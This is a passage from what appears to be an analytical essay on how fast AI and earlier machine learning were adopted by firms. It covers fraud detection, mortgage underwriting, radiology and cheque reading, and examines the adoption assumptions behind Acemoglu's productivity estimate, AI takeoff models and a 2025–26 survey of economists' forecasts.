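Demand explains part of what happened, because doctors ordered more scans and any time the software saved went towards a growing queue. Liability also mattered, since the radiologist signs the report and answers for its mistakes. In a mock-jury experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, about 73% of participants sided against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI program had flagged, compared with about 56% when no AI was involved. Radiologists who know this have a reason to check every flag, which uses up some of the time the software was meant to save.

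Through the end of 2025, software read medical images without a radiologist only in small niches. The European Union approved ChestLink in 2022 to report on healthy chest X-rays by itself. In a Danish study of this kind of automation at four hospitals the following year, the software caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays but could have cleared only 7.8% of all patients with enough confidence to work alone, because most patients had something wrong with them.

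The strongest evidence for AI in radiology comes from breast screening, where the older software had failed. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which software first scored the risk, and then one radiologist read low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones. Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Results published in early 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings with the software and 1.76 without it. A weaker system would be expected to leave more of these cancers undetected at screening.

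The software in the trial both improved accuracy and saved labour, which no earlier tool in this history had done on such a scale. A radiologist still read every mammogram. Sweden could cut readings almost in half because two radiologists had been reading each mammogram, as in much of Europe. American screening normally uses one, so the same saving there would require the software to read some mammograms without a radiologist, and someone else would have to be accountable for the cancers it missed.

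## Where did earlier machine learning spread quickly, and why?

Expert systems and medical decision tools are a biased sample of early AI, because researchers tend to study disappointments. Several other systems from before 2020 became routine within about ten years, mostly in banking and on the internet, and few of the people they affected had heard of them. One of the most successful was an expert system, but most used machine learning, in which a program learns rules or weights from past examples, so nobody had to interview a specialist to get the rules.

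### Fraud detection on payment cards

HNC Software of San Diego introduced Falcon, a program for detecting card fraud, in September 1992. Falcon uses a neural network, a set of simple equations linked so that the output of one feeds into the next. HNC trained it on past card transactions, both legitimate and fraudulent. The training software compared the network's answer for each transaction with the right one and adjusted the weights in the equations to reduce the error. According to *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud* (Strickland, 1993), a press release copied to a mailing list, Falcon then estimated the probability that each purchase was fraudulent by comparing it with the cardholder's habits and the latest trends in fraud.

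By 1998, 23 of MasterCard's 25 largest issuing banks used Falcon, according to American Banker's *MasterCard Developing Fraud-Fighting Software*. In 1999 it covered 260 million cardholders worldwide (ATM Marketplace, 1999). By October 2001, HNC's products helped screen 85% of American credit card transactions, according to CU Times' *Major Vendor Now Bids to Throw Neural Net Over Money Launderers* (2001). The 85% probably came from HNC, but it is consistent with MasterCard's count of banks. If Falcon screened 1% of transactions in its first year, reaching 85% nine years later implies that b is about 0.7 on the logistic curve, so going from 10% to 90% would take a little over six years. The 1% is a guess, but a lower starting point would imply an even faster spread.

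Falcon fitted into a process that was already electronic. Shops sent purchases to the card issuer for approval, so the data arrived without anyone typing it in, and the bank could act on the score by refusing the payment. Small banks did not have to install Falcon themselves. HNC Software's annual report for 1997, *Form 10-K/A-1* (1998), describes how First Data, the largest processor of card receipts for banks, offered Falcon to its own customers and paid HNC by the number of transactions. Visa also had its own scoring service, to which more than 1,500 member banks subscribed.

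Integration still took time and effort. HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (1999) put installation at two to six months and said customers usually recovered their costs within a year, though a sale could take 18 months because buyers thought changing such an important system was risky. HNC's chief executive described a longer process at an investor conference, in a transcript filed by Fair Isaac (2002), which was buying the company. He said customers liked the results but had found the work painful and had taken two years to get the program running and tuned. He had a reason to exaggerate, because he was promoting a new product that was supposed to make this easier. Banks still bought the original program despite the difficulty of installing it.

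American credit card fraud losses did fall, from 18 cents per $100 of spending in 1992 to 5.2 cents in 2012, according to *Payment Fraud, Then and Now* by FICO (formerly Fair Isaac), which sells Falcon. But banks had also introduced verification codes in the magnetic stripe and stricter rules for activating new cards, and nobody has separated the effects of these measures from Falcon's.

HNC had less success selling similar technology for other uses. Its report for 1998 listed nine recently announced products, none of which had won significant acceptance. One was VeriComp, which looked for fraudulent claims by injured workers and had also been on the previous year's list. It had not caught on even though insurers were losing an estimated $5 billion a year to this kind of fraud. One likely reason card-fraud detection spread faster is that cardholders report strange purchases within weeks,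 whereas an insurer may need a long investigation to learn whether a worker is really injured.

### Mortgage underwriting

American lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy them. In the early 1990s, lenders' underwriters, who judge whether a borrower is a good risk, still checked most applications by hand, largely against the two companies' published guidelines.

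Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector in 1995, after a pilot the year before. It used statistical rules drawn from the performance of past loans. Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter in June 1995, and its builders called it an expert system (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997, *Desktop Underwriter*). Its early versions mostly automated Fannie Mae's guidelines, which, like the rules for the Finnish bank's loan system, had the advantage of already being written down. GE's mortgage insurance business had a system that was part hand-written and part learned from examples. Golibersuch (1995) reported that it took 11 months to build and that underwriters agreed with 98% of its approvals in the first month.

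*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) gives the best account of adoption. In the first half of 1997, lenders ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either program. Use jumped in 1998, when falling interest rates brought a rush of refinancing and lenders could not hire underwriters fast enough, and it levelled off at just over 60% in 2001. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) puts the share of all home mortgages underwritten automatically, including on lenders' own systems, at about two-thirds by 2002. If two-thirds was the ceiling, b was about 0.6, close to the figure for subsidised health records.

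The number of lenders using underwriting software was a poor guide to how much they used it. Within two years of Loan Prospector's release, 700 lenders were using it, but they scored little more than 1,000 mortgages a week with it, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. That is about three loans per lender every two weeks. In 1998, some 750 lenders were sending Desktop Underwriter more than 30,000 submissions a day, or 40 each, as National Mortgage News' *Fannie Offers New Version of DU* reported. The programs differ, and a lender may submit a loan more than once, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

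Cost held lenders back at first. Freddie Mac claimed that its program cut closing costs by $300 to $650 per loan, but in late 1995 an approval cost about $400, and one lender told a trade magazine, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." The programs also did not connect well with lenders' other software. Neither company accepted the other's approvals, so a lender who wanted to sell to both had to pay twice. Most lenders chose the program of whichever company already bought more of their loans.

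They adopted anyway because an approval from the program meant the loan met the buyer's standard, an assurance no rival software could offer. Loans the government insured through the Federal Housing Administration had a different standard, and automation lagged there. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market* reports that lenders had automated only 29.9% of these loans in 2000. Credit scores needed almost no integration. All three national credit bureaus sold Fair Isaac's scores for a fee per use, and lenders were already buying credit reports from the bureaus.

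Fannie Mae had hoped to cut processing from eight weeks to five days. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that early adopters saved three to four days on each approved loan, though rejections came faster. The programs affected lending much more than processing time. Underwriters working by hand usually wanted a borrower's debt payments to stay below 36% of income, but Loan Prospector sometimes accepted as much as 72% if the borrower had other strengths. Its early users lent more than early users of Desktop Underwriter did to borrowers in the same neighbourhoods and income groups, by about 5% of the borrower's annual income. House prices rose faster where Loan Prospector's early users had a larger share of the market.

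Economists disagree about how much this mattered nationally, partly because they assume different speeds of adoption. In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen show that the technology of the 1990s helped lenders compete outside their home states, but conclude that it did not materially affect house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan object that this conclusion partly assumes that lenders adopted the programs as soon as they came out. Adoption was actually slower, and its timing fits the rise in prices better. Economists who get the adoption curve wrong can therefore misjudge a technology's effect even in hindsight.

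### Cheques

Banks had printed account numbers on cheques in magnetic ink for decades so that machines could read them, but in the 1990s clerks still had to type in the amounts. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a neural network from AT&T's laboratories that could read the amounts. The equipment maker NCR put it into its cheque-reading systems in June 1996. By the late 1990s it was reading over 10% of all American cheques, according to *Deep Learning*, a 2015 review by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

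Banks considered a cheque-reading system worth buying even if it read only half the cheques correctly, as long as it misread no more than 1% and sent the rest to a clerk. The new system read 82% of business cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. It was useful despite its errors because it could reject the hard cheques and leave them to clerks who were already there.

The technique's success with cheques did not lead other fields to adopt it. Most computer vision researchers ignored this kind of network until one won an image recognition contest in 2012, sixteen years after banks started using it.

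### Search results, adverts and recommendations

Internet companies adopted machine learning faster than anyone, because one software release could bring it to every customer. In 1998 Amazon introduced recommendations based on which products customers bought together. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, two Netflix executives, estimated in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours Netflix customers watched. In 2018 a YouTube executive put YouTube's share at over 70%. Both figures come from the companies, and some viewers would surely have found the same programmes without a recommendation.

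Machine learning paid off in online advertising because better predictions of clicks were worth money immediately. Google charges advertisers per click, so the value of showing an advert is the price per click multiplied by the chance of a click. An advert that pays $2 per click and has a 1% chance of being clicked earns 2 cents on average each time it appears, while one that pays $1 and has a 3% chance earns 3 cents. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes Google's system for estimating these chances, which kept learning as new clicks came in.

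Viewers did not have to learn anything or change a routine to get a different list of films, so most of the diffusion came with the release. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that deployment is not diffusion therefore does not apply very well here.

Google was more cautious with its main product. The investor Anand Rajaraman reported in 2008 that, according to Google's research director Peter Norvig, engineers still hand-tuned the formula for ranking search results, although a machine-learned version was about as good. They worried that a learned formula might fail badly on unusual searches. Google did not announce until 2015 that a machine-learning system, RankBrain, had become one of the most important parts of its ranking. The company had the data, the specialists and full control of the product, but it waited for years because its engineers wanted to understand what the formula did.

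### The slow cases

Outside these niches, machine learning was rare. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on a 2018 Census Bureau survey of 850,000 American firms. Fewer than 6% of them used machine learning, machine vision, voice recognition, language processing or automated guided vehicles. Most very large firms used at least one of these, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to about 18%.

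The survey probably missed a good deal of indirect use. By 2001 HNC's software was screening most American card payments, including those at shops that could correctly have told the Census Bureau they used no machine learning. Any survey that asks firms what technology they have shares this weakness. But it doesn't change the main finding that few firms had put machine learning into their own operations.

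Computer vision was among the slowest kinds of machine learning to spread, largely because of its cost. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A perfect vision system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, less than it would cost to build and maintain. They estimated that, at the costs of the time, the visual tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for such tasks across the economy.

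AT&T automated its telephone exchanges more slowly than any of these. The automatic switch dates from around 1890, but AT&T started replacing its operators only in the late 1910s, had automated a little over half of the American network by 1940, and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) argue that it took so long because nearly every other part of the business depended on the operators. (This Feigenbaum is not the one who led Dendral.) Customers needed new telephones and had to learn to dial, and AT&T had to adapt the rest of its equipment and organisation before it could begin. Even then, automatic switches were profitable only in large cities until their cost came down.

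Electric motors and computers followed a similar course. Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, found that motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations, and reached half only around 1920. The large gains came when owners stopped driving all their machines from one central shaft and rearranged the factory around machines with their own motors. This reorganisation is a complementary investment, meaning spending that a technology needs before it raises productivity. Computers required firms to reorganise their offices, and their effect on productivity was hard to see for years. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, notes that they still produced gains sooner than steam, whose gains in Britain came only after 1830. He expects AI to be quicker than earlier technologies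 too, but he is extrapolating from very few cases.

### Which conditions mattered?

Five conditions may separate the fast cases from the slow ones: inputs that are already digital, one owner of the whole workflow, an outcome that someone can measure quickly, errors that do little harm, and a vendor that serves many customers.

| System | Spread | Digital inputs | One owner | Quick outcome | Cheap errors | Shared vendor |
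|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud detection | 85% of US transactions in 9 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheque reading | Over 10% of US cheques within about 4 years | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendations | Most viewing on Netflix and YouTube | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mortgage underwriting | Over 60% of eligible loans in 6 years | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Telephone switching | Over half the US network in about 20 years | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
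| Vision in a small bakery | Rare | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The table has six cases and five conditions, chosen by someone who already knows how the cases turned out, so almost any pattern could appear by chance. It is more useful for ruling conditions out than for proving that they work.

Single ownership is the weakest of the five explanations. AT&T owned the exchanges, the wires and the telephones, yet it needed decades, while thousands of independent mortgage lenders moved within a few years. An owner has the authority to change everything a new system touches, but still has to make the changes. Falcon and the cheque reader required very little other change, because each took over one step and passed on its result in the form the next step already used. How much else has to change seems to distinguish the fast cases from the slow ones better than ownership does.

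A shared vendor matters because it spreads the cost of building a system over many decisions. In the bakery example, the system saves $2,880 a year per baker, so one that cost $100,000 a year would need about 35 bakers to break even. No small bakery has that many, but a vendor serving a thousand bakeries would reach thousands of bakers. Netflix and Google needed no vendor because each had enormous numbers of customers of its own, and Digital's XCON paid for itself for the same reason. The condition is therefore that someone can spread the cost over enough decisions, and a vendor is one way to meet it if installing the system in each bakery is cheap.

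Mortgage underwriting is an exception to this pattern. A borrower may default years after the loan, and one bad loan can lose more than a lender earns on many good ones, so this should have been among the last jobs anyone automated. It was possible for two reasons. Freddie Mac already had records of how earlier loans had turned out, so it could build its rules without waiting years for results. And a lender that sold an approved loan passed most of the risk of default to the buyer, so most of the losses from errors did not fall on the firm deciding whether to adopt.

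Machine learning also spread more easily where inputs were already digital or handled by machine. Cheques were paper, but they already went through a machine, and adding a reader to it was much easier than setting up cameras to check the flour in every bakery.

Seeing results quickly seems to matter more for whether a system does any good than for whether it spreads. Falcon's customers could count their fraud losses every month, and Google could count clicks, so both had reason to drop a version that did worse. American radiologists adopted mammography software about as fast as lenders adopted automated underwriting, but the cancers it missed took years to appear, and so did the evidence that it was not helping.

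## What do forecasts of AI's economic impact assume about adoption?

Any forecast of AI's economic impact depends on how much of the economy will use AI, and how deeply. Some forecasters choose a number for this and defend it, while others leave it out, in effect assuming that firms adopt AI as soon as it is good enough.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise American total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu started from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. When a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, total productivity rises by about

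(share of GDP in the affected tasks) × (average cost saving in those tasks)

To find the share, he used a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4 to judge how much of each of 19,265 work tasks AI could do. He discarded every task where the answer was half or less, weighted the rest by wages, and got 20% of the economy. He then multiplied this by 23%, his figure for the share of such tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years, and got 4.6%.

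For the cost saving he averaged two studies. In one, people with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. In the other, customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved enquiries about 14% faster. The average is 27%, but this applies only to labour, which makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned. The whole calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

AI would therefore raise productivity by 0.66% in total over ten years, or about 0.064% a year.

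Acemoglu also tried a larger cost saving by including an experiment in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with an AI tool, which raised the total to 0.89%. But he argued that the studies covered easy tasks, where it is clear what a good result looks like. Diagnosing a persistent cough is a hard task in his sense, because doctors often never learn the right answer, so AI has little to learn from. Allowing for hard tasks lowered his estimate by about a quarter.

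The share of tasks AI affects matters far more than the saving on each. If AI did all the affected work perfectly and at no cost, the economy would save 4.6% of its costs and output would rise by less than 5%. Better AI could exceed that limit only by raising the share, which depends on the 23%.

### Where the 23% comes from

Acemoglu took the 23% from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), the computer vision study that also supplied the bakery example. It is the share of pay for visual tasks that firms could profitably automate. To find it, Svanberg and colleagues identified 414 visual tasks in American businesses, asked people who knew the work how accurate an automated system would have to be, and compared the cost of a system that accurate with the wages it would save.

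Acemoglu took a share measured on visual tasks, which account for only 1.6% of American pay, and applied it to a fifth of the economy. He wrote that this was "not an innocuous step" and that he had no other source for AI outside computer vision.

The 23% is the share of pay for visual tasks that would have been worth automating at the costs of the time if every firm had acted at once, so it is not a ten-year forecast either. Svanberg and colleagues' projections depended on how fast the cost of a complete system fell. If it fell 50% a year, half of the pay for visual tasks would be worth automating by 2026, but if it fell 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

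Acemoglu's forecast is thus pessimistic about how many tasks are worth automating. But it is optimistic about adoption, because it assumes that firms will automate all of those tasks within ten years and get the full cost savings. The history of expert systems gives reason to doubt this second assumption, since most of the early systems Gill traced met their economic targets, yet their owners stopped using them.

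The study also assumed that each firm builds its own system. Svanberg and colleagues took the engineering cost from a single project that cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or nearly $3 million over the five-year life they assumed. Changing the price of computing made little difference to their results, while engineering, data and the required accuracy mattered more. In the study, even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

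Their maintenance figure, about a seventh of the building cost each year, would be far too low for a system like Digital's R1, which took more labour to maintain each year than it had taken to develop.

Automation becomes worthwhile for much more work when a vendor builds one system for many firms. Svanberg and colleagues found that if a single system did each visual task for the whole economy, automation would be worthwhile for 88% of the pay. Two years later, a team including several of the same researchers let firms in their model automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person, because the last few points of accuracy cost the most (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). With each firm building its own system, 10.8% of the pay was worth automating, and over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. The share of pay worth automating rose to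 96.7% when firms shared systems within narrowly defined industries, and to 99.6% with one system for the whole economy.

The table puts these shares into Acemoglu's formula and leaves his other numbers alone.

| Assumption | Share of exposed work worth automating | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system, Li and colleagues | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Each firm builds its own system, Svanberg and colleagues | 23% | 0.7% |
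| The same, with free data and computing and a small engineering team | 49% | 1.4% |
| One system serves the whole economy, Svanberg and colleagues | 88% | 2.5% |
| One system serves the whole economy, Li and colleagues | 99.6% | 2.9% |

The estimate varies ninefold, although the saving on each task is the same in every row.

Language models look more like the bottom of the table than the top, because a company that subscribes to one shares its development cost with millions of other users. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language carries over between settings better than vision does, and that text is cheaper to collect than images. They still expect many firms to need a version adapted to their own products and procedures. Some of the same researchers call this "last mile" customisation in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, and argue that computer vision is enough like language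 models to have similar economic effects. An AI agent that did the customisation itself would weaken that argument, because engineers' time is the largest part of the cost.

The bottom rows show what automation would be worthwhile once every firm had joined a shared system, so they are not adoption forecasts either. A vendor would still have to sell the system to those firms. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that any vendor would win more than a fraction of its market, partly because companies resist change and dislike handing over their data. In their simulations, shared systems brought a great deal of automation within a decade if their reach grew by 20% a year, but took several decades to do so at 5%.

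Using vision as the reference class therefore probably makes Acemoglu's profitable share too low for language tasks, while assuming that firms act on every profitable opportunity makes adoption too fast. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. Acemoglu thought 0.66% was probably an upper bound because he had left out low corporate investment in AI and the cost of reorganising work. He also cited research that puts the unproductive early phase of digital technologies at 20 years or more. These factors would make 0.66% an upper bound if the 23% profitable share were right, but not with a shared system at the prices in the lower rows.

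### Other numbers in the same formula

Forecasters who use Acemoglu's method with different adoption figures get very different answers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) drops the 23% on the ground that running AI costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. It also extrapolates from experiments with successive models to a productivity gain of 175.1% on each task, where Acemoglu had 27%. The product is

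0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

or about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's figure. Dropping the 23% accounts for a factor of more than four.

This estimate has two problems. Cheap computing does not make automation profitable by itself, because most of the cost is not computing, as the bakery example shows. The estimate also counts a 175.1% rise in output per hour as a 175.1% cost saving. A worker who produces 2.751 times as much per hour does each task for 36% of the old labour cost, a saving of 64%. At that saving, the formula gives about 7%, still eleven times Acemoglu's result.

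Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) deals with timing more directly by combining Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on the spread of earlier technologies. It projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so most of the benefit arrives after the ten years that Acemoglu considered. They also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year, depending partly on adoption and on the share of tasks worth automating. These estimates are eight to twenty times Acemoglu's annual figure.

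*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu presents his estimate as covering AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could have one. This is largely fair, since he assumes that for ten years AI will neither speed up science enough to matter nor create valuable new kinds of work. His number is a reasonable estimate of what firms would gain by using the AI of 2023 on existing tasks. It is of little use for predicting the effects of transformative AI, because his assumptions exclude the developments that would bring it about.

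### Takeoff and growth models

Researchers who study AI takeoff usually build models in which AI speeds up research, research improves AI, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built one of the most influential of these models for *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily automate all of them. His central estimate was about three years.

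The definition's assumption about adoption is in the word "readily". A task qualifies if organisations that made it a priority could profitably make the necessary engineering and workflow changes within a year. This allows for some integration cost, but it concerns what organisations could do, so a three-year takeoff could be complete even if most of them had not started. Digital's R1 would almost have passed this test, since it was in regular use thirteen months after McDermott's first offer, though it did not yet fit the plant's procedures.

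A one-year limit is more plausible for an AI company that automates its own research than for a hospital. Davidson's definition is reasonable for studying takeoff, which was his purpose, but it would be a mistake to read his three years as a forecast of how long the rest of the economy will take.

Another model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), tracks investment in more detail. Spending on chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

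GATE does include delays. It imposes adjustment costs on both computing equipment and other capital, so an economy cannot build a decade's worth of data centres in a year. It also accounts for energy limits and for tasks that improve at different speeds. But a single imaginary planner makes all the economy's investment decisions to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption, so the model leaves out the time it takes to persuade individual firms to buy AI. Workers whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good, depending on the setting the user picks.

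Epoch AI lists many simplifications in GATE, including a fixed set of tasks and a simple rule for when AI takes them over. For adoption, the kind of delay in the model matters, because a shortage of computers was not what kept the use of expert systems shallow. Raising GATE's adjustment costs on capital could imitate slow adoption, but it would also slow the growth of computing power and therefore of AI's abilities. That makes it hard to represent an economy in which AI is very good but few organisations have reorganised around it.

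### Weak links and the limit on gains

The tasks that AI does not do can limit growth even when adoption is quick. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in the model still accelerates less than one might expect, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and the tasks that people still do, which Jones calls "weak links", improve slowly.

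The simplest version needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a share s of the time in a job becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before. Work that took 1 hour now takes 1 − s hours, so output per hour rises by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − s)

A lawyer who needs ten hours for a contract would need eight if AI did the two hours of drafting (s = 0.2), and could then produce 1.25 times as many contracts. If AI did nine of the ten hours (s = 0.9), the lawyer could produce ten times as many. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 would double that to twenty times, so automating the last few tasks increases output the most.

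If the AI does its share of the work at ten times human speed rather than instantly, the gain is 1.22 times with 20% of the job automated and 5.3 times with 90%. New work also reduces the gain. If the AI is instant but the lawyer has to spend half an hour checking its output, the gain falls from 1.25 to 1.18 times with 20% automated and from 10 to 6.7 times with 90%. The proportional loss is larger at 90% because checking adds more relative to the work the lawyer still has to do.

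The limit is strict for a job whose steps all have to be done. It is looser for a whole economy, where people can buy more of what has become cheap and less of what has not. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when people want tasks in fixed proportions and one when they keep spending the same share of their money on each task. If σ is below one and workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, the limit becomes

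(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the value Acemoglu considers plausible, the exponent is 2, and the limit is 1.56 times for s = 0.2 and 100 times for s = 0.9. So weak links limit the growth from automating part of the economy, but that limit can be very large.

The relevant s is the share of work that AI does in practice. Acemoglu estimates this share at 4.6%, while Davidson's 20% and 100% refer to the share AI could readily do. Much of the apparent disagreement between economists and takeoff researchers comes from using these two quantities in similar formulas.

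### What economists and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for these assumptions separately. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

All respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and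 that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay adoption.

Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a slightly lower chance, 12.6%. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in American GDP.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
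|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Even if machines outperformed people at most things, the economists expected growth a little below the roughly 4% average of the American boom from 1951 to 1973. No group forecast growth near the rate of around 30% a year that some economists and AI researchers have discussed. In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

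Respondents also forecast adoption directly, as the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. That share was an estimated 3.35% in 2024. The economists expected it to reach 10.1% in 2030 and 40% in 2050 overall, or 24.2% and 62% if progress was rapid.

If the eventual ceiling is all work hours, the economists' overall forecast for 2024 to 2030 implies a steepness b of about 0.2 on the logistic curve. The rapid scenario implies about 0.37, the rate at which cars replaced horses. From 2030 to 2050, both values fall to between 0.08 and 0.09, close to the rate at which the American railway network grew. It is hard to see why AI that had surpassed people at most tasks would spread as slowly as railways, which required laying track. The economists may have had a lower ceiling in mind, or they may have been cautious about forecasting 25 years ahead.

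The forecasts also imply modest gains where people do use AI. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected total factor productivity to grow about one percentage point a year faster than it had been, adding roughly 5% by 2030. If people use AI in another 21% of work hours by then, it would save about a quarter of the cost of each of those hours. The same calculation for their overall forecast gives 17%, not far from Acemoglu's 14.4%. This is a crude comparison of medians from different questions, but it suggests that many of the economists imagined a much better AI that people would mostly use as they used the assistants of 2025.

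Economists' forecasts differ more because they disagree about AI's economic effects than because they disagree about how capable AI will be. To test the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mainly disagree about how quickly AI will improve, Karger and colleagues split up the total spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84% was the uncertainty that each economist reported, 16.1% came from economists expecting different effects from the same level of AI, and 0.3% came from disagreement about how capable AI would be. For the share of Americans in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounted for 39.7% of the spread and disagreement about capability for 0.2%.

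One weakness of this method is that Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute over which of those two would happen counted as a dispute about economic effects. A rough check suggests that this does not change the result. The median forecast was 2.0% growth in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, and the middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%. Differences of that size would explain about 2% of the total spread, far less than disagreement about effects.

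Other problems with the survey are harder to measure. Economists who chose the rapid scenario may have pictured different machines, and Karger and colleagues accept that this could make the result less clear. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently beside the questions, which may have pulled answers towards those rates. The sample may also have left out the people who expect the fastest change.

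A separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey did, but its forecasts for the economy were almost the same. If that pattern holds, better AI will not change economists' minds about growth without evidence of faster adoption or of larger gains from it.

### One AI system and two adoption curves

An example with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose that in year 0 a company releases an AI system that can instantly do a fifth of the work in any job, and the system never improves. By the limit above, a firm that uses it fully produces 1.25 times as much as before. Firms making up 1% of the economy use it fully from the start. Full use then spreads along a logistic curve towards every firm, and no worker changes employer.

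Adoption goes from 10% to 90% in 5 years in one economy and in 20 years in the other. The slower pace is close to the one implied by the economists' overall forecast for this decade. If A is the share of the economy that uses the system fully, output is 1 + 0.25A times what it would have been without AI.

| After ten years | 10% to 90% in 5 years | 10% to 90% in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy using AI fully | 98.5% | 8.3% |
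| Output, if AI does a fifth of each job | 1.25 times | 1.02 times |
| Output, if AI does nine-tenths of each job | 9.9 times | 1.75 times |

Suppose two economies have the same technology. After ten years, the first is 25% richer and the second is 2% richer, and the second doesn't catch up until year 40. An economist who measured the second economy's gains in year 10 could easily conclude that the technology was not very useful.

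The last row shows the same calculation for a system that does nine-tenths of each job. Slow adoption still greatly reduces the gain, but output is 75% higher after ten years, which adds almost six percentage points a year to growth. Sufficiently capable AI can therefore transform an economy even if only a twelfth of it has adopted the technology. On these assumptions, the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario looks far too low.

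The result changes if the adopters are all in the same few industries. Suppose people want software, hospital care and housing in fixed proportions, and the 8.3% of the economy that uses AI consists of entire industries such as software. Workers can move to the other industries, but those are no more productive than before. Output then rises by only 8% in ten years, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. That happens to be the gap between the economists' growth forecast for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario and their overall forecast.

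Slow adoption alone does not justify a forecast of modest growth from very capable AI. The forecaster also has to expect adoption to stay concentrated in industries whose products cannot replace what other industries make. Adoption of earlier machine learning stayed concentrated in this way, spreading through banking and internet companies but not reaching most other firms.

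## How fast has AI spread through firms since 2023, and what has it changed?

About a quarter of American firms used AI in autumn 2026. Most used it for a small part of their work, and few had seen any effect on their output or staff numbers.

### The count of firms

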